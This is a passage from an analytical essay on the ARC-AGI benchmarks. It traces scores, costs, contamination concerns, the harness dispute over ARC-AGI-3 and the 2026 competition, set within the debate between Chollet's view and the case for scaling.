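The entries were much stronger combined than any one was alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) mentions that a large combination of contest programs could score 81% on the private tasks, so different programs were evidently solving different puzzles. This was an achievement, but also a warning about the benchmark, because specialised methods that used little compute could already solve most of the test between them.

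Scores were also rising on the public leaderboard, where entrants could use closed models. In early December, shortly before the o3 test, ARC Prize reported that Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. He had an LLM write up to 500 programs per puzzle over several rounds, building new prompts from earlier attempts while keeping the pool of candidates varied. He beat Greenblatt's verified score by more than 10 points with about a quarter as many programs. A team from MIT and Cornell got 47.5% with test-time training.

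### The o3 test

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize presented o3's results alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had asked for tests at two levels of computation:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 400 public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

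The larger runs passed Chollet's 80% mark, and both public scores were well above the paid internet workers' two-attempt average of 60%.

ARC Prize says the larger runs used about 172 times as much computation. On the semi-private tasks, almost all of the increase went on making more attempts, since the token counts work out at about 56,000 per attempt in both runs. o3 solved about 12 more tasks in every 100, which cut its failures nearly in half. That is about 1.6 points per doubling of computation, compared with Greenblatt's 3, though gains usually shrink as a score gets closer to 100%. The average time per task rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8. On the public tasks, the token counts suggest that computation increased only about 86 times, a mismatch that ARC Prize doesn't explain.

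The extra computation therefore accounts for only the last part of the rise. With six attempts, o3 already scored higher than Greenblatt thought his method could reach with 2 million samples from GPT-4o. The number of attempts exaggerates the difference in computation, because each of o3's attempts was far longer than one of Greenblatt's short Python programs. Even so, the model itself had changed in a way OpenAI hadn't fully explained.

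The cost is uncertain because o3 had no public price at the time. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that on the day of the announcement, ARC Prize listed $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each. It gave no figure for the larger run. On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated using the prices of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimates about tenfold. On 10 December 2025, it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. That puts the semi-private runs at $2,680 and $456,000, or about $27 and $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The o3 figures are all estimates of what OpenAI would have charged a customer, which may be very different from what it spent.

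ARC Prize gave the 75.7% run first place on the public leaderboard, but the 87.5% run was far over the $10,000 limit. Neither run could win the prize because o3 was a closed model. The 87.5% score doesn't show that o3 would have passed the prize threshold, because it came from the semi-private set and beat the threshold by only two or three tasks in 100, which is small enough to be luck.

A more serious caveat is that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. The set exists for training, Chollet had said that some practice was fair, and MindsAI had used millions of puzzles. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without this training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much it had helped. The semi-private tasks also weren't perfectly secret, because ARC Prize had already run GPT-4o on them through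 OpenAI's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but the private tasks would have been a cleaner test.

### The o3 that customers got

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing ones as wrong.

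At the high setting, the model answered 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks.

OpenAI said the released model was a different one with less computation available. The company had tuned it for chat and other products and hadn't trained it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize couldn't test them separately. The released o3 still scored about ten times as high on its medium setting as GPT-4o had with simple prompting, but customers could not buy the system that had scored 75.7%, let alone 87.5%.

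## Did scaling or new ideas beat the tests?

Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough, but he didn't think it was AGI, partly because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In ARC Prize's announcement, he also used o3 as evidence against scaling. Scores on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote. He concluded that o3 must contain a new idea.

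Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game, while a second model judges which ones look promising. A chain of thought that lists the steps for solving a puzzle works like a program written in English. If he was right, o3 was a form of the program search guided by deep learning that he had recommended in June. But he noted that software can't run an English program on the examples to check it, so o3 had to rely on a model's judgement. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had produced and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learns by playing against itself.

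Supporters of scaling could give a simpler explanation, that o3 may just have had more reinforcement learning and test-time compute than o1. Patel's friends in AI had expected developers to add both to an LLM, and OpenAI had already done so with o1. Chollet admitted that he was speculating, and one of his reasons was weak. He thought o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a puzzle because it had to explore a huge number of paths. But the larger run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and these were no longer than the attempts in the smaller run, so repetition alone accounts for the total. OpenAI could have picked the most common answer, as Jack Cole's team did, without a second model to choose among the attempts. There may still have been a search within each attempt, but the published numbers can be explained without one.

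Whether o3 supports Chollet's claim depends on what "scaling" means. If it means only making base LLMs bigger, o3 supports him, because four years of that had barely raised the score. If it also includes more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, o3 supports his opponents.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without practice. ARC Prize launched that version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025, with harder grid puzzles of the same kind. The software firm IntuitionLabs reports that models up to and including GPT-5 scored very low on it. GPT-5 came out after o3, so Chollet's forecast was probably too generous to o3.

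Nobody in the 2025 competition came near 85% either. NVIDIA's team, NVARC, won with 24% after fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. The ARChitects, who had won the year before, scored 16.5%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls the "refinement loop" the theme of the year. In such a loop, a system attempts a puzzle, gets feedback, and uses the feedback to improve its next attempt. Greenblatt's software did this in 2024 by showing GPT-4o its failed programs and prompting it to correct them. Test-time training refines a model's weights in a similar way.

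On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for the company Poetiq, the first above 50%. Poetiq used a refinement loop, in which its software has a commercial LLM write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the LLM fix errors. According to The Decoder, the software then combines several independent runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also passed 50% soon afterwards, so Poetiq led the models themselves only briefly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70% early in 2026, and by November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

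Chollet could fairly claim Poetiq's loop as support, since it built and tested a new program for each puzzle. The models' own progress is harder to classify. ARC Prize's results from autumn 2026 allow a rough test of size, because Anthropic released three models of the same generation within about two weeks:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 89.0% | 61.3% |
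| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | 98.5% | 93.3% |

Anthropic's bigger models did better, especially on the harder puzzles, but the company may also have trained the three models differently, so size may not explain the whole gap. Even Haiku, a small model, beat GPT-5.2, which had been OpenAI's leading model ten months earlier. Size is unlikely to explain that result, so better training probably helped a lot too.

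Some entrants did not use LLMs. *ARC Prize 2025* reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program search that uses no neural network and solved 13% of the public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's model, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, more than NVARC's winning 24%, though the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles. This is modest evidence for Chollet's view that neural networks and program search work better together, but LLMs scored far higher without any separate search program.

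### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 would meet Chollet's condition for changing his mind only if the model had not trained on material designed to anticipate the test. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that leading models still reason well only in areas their training covered, and that this has led to "new forms of benchmark contamination".

Models receive the grids as digits, and each digit stands for a colour on the ARC website. ARC Prize noticed models using the right colours in their reasoning although nobody had told them which digit stood for which colour. The models must have learned this from ARC material in their training data.

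Models could have learned the colour code from a few of the public puzzles, which are all over the internet, so knowing it isn't evidence that they had seen the hidden ones. But it does make it hard to tell how new the hidden puzzles were to them. Four leading AI companies published ARC scores alongside their models in 2025, so they also had a commercial reason to train their models on similar puzzles. A company could generate millions of these without seeing a hidden one.

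### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player gets a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, but no instructions. The player isn't told which cells form an object, what each action does or how to win. A person might press a key, see a square move, and work out several moves later that it has to reach a door. The player therefore has to find the kind of evidence that the static puzzles provided at the start.

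The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It is based on how many actions the AI took on each level compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. An AI could win many games by trial and error and still score badly.

The 100% human baseline also appears to be higher than a typical player's score. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

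At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.51% on the games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%. That low score favored Chollet's side, because ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the games.

### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Bigio and Sanders argued in July that GPT-5.6's low score was largely due to ARC Prize's harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

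OpenAI's researchers changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair. That is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but less so for comparing them with people, because the models in this set-up forget their plans after every move and people don't.

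Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score to 95.4% on the public games with a harness called Schema. Schema has GPT-5.6 write the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan ahead. The researchers used more reasoning effort to rerun games that had scored below 80% and kept the better result, which inflates the score, and hidden games might be harder. Even so, a rise from 13% to 95% is very large, especially without any change to the model's weights. GPT-5.6 evidently had most of the abilities it needed, but not a good enough way to use them. Building and testing an explicit program is also close to what Chollet had asked for in 2024.

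GPT-6 Astra then did something similar without Schema. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model came from work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. That is closer to what Chollet's opponents had predicted, although Astra's rules and shorthand look a lot like the programs he thought LLMs couldn't build for themselves.

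ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard one let Astra carry forward notes it selected. The other, a "provider adapter", kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

In those tests, extra reasoning helped Astra mainly in the standard harness, where the model kept losing track of the game. Its score there rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off.

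Reinforcement learning shaped Astra's weights, so its 96.7% with reasoning switched off doesn't count as a win for base LLMs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reserves the term "base LLM" for models such as GPT-4.5 that answer once without extended reasoning. A model playing a game instead gets feedback after every move, and it may do some of its reasoning in the notes it writes as it plays.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted that it had made this mistake itself. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a huge improvement in two months. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the latest ones, and the adapter score for Claude comes from ARC Prize's results table:

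| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. With the adapters, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test can barely separate them. The standard scores still differ widely, but they partly measure how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning.

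### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. A year earlier, the winning score was 24%.

Because this was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the organisers had decided in advance to give the grand prize to the top scorer, whether or not they reached 85%. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed $425,000 for first place, subject to conditions such as publishing the code, and offered a separate bonus for passing 85%. Faisal reports that the four teams shared a bonus of $150,000 and that Chen won about $450,000 in all, including paper prizes.

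The result was still an achievement, because nobody had reached 85% in the 2024 contest, even on easier puzzles. Chen's system also ran offline on limited hardware. The contest budget was $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard notes, whereas o3's larger run would have cost a customer an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. The biggest commercial models couldn't enter, so model size alone can't explain the result.

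LLMs may still have contributed. NVARC had built its 2025 winner on a small language model, and entrants were free to do the same. The first press reports gave Chen's score but not his method, so they don't show how much his system relied on an LLM. Another entry suggests that a team could make some progress without one. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard, which is better than the 2025 winner but far below 85%.

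Progress on the games was slower. Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, but nobody won its $700,000 Grand Prize. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first paper prize for a system that records everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. Like the harness dispute, this suggests that memory is a large part of the problem.

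### Is the target moving?

ARC Prize's founders have revised their view of LLM-based systems but do not accept that these systems are AGI. After the 2025 contest, ARC Prize wrote that AGI was unsolved and that new ideas were "still needed." When OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% score as a sign that the AGI era had begun, Knoop answered, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

An obvious objection is that Chollet and Knoop release a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, which they don't deny. ARC Prize says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so they have to change as AI improves. Chollet also gave a stopping point in December 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

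The record partly supports them. Chollet had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, long before o3, and he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 wouldn't amount to AGI, so he didn't invent that answer after Astra's success. But the designers look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch mostly shows that they found some. How long the test stays hard is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for five years before o3. Claude Fable 5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of the test's launch, and Astra, with the help of its adapter, almost completed ARC-AGI-3 in under six. If the remaining gap is measured by whether designers can find tasks that stay hard, it has been closing fast.

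ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. They accept that AI can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Many people would already call that invention. The new test may also be harder to reconcile with Chollet's stopping point, because most people can easily learn a simple game, but few can easily come up with a new idea.
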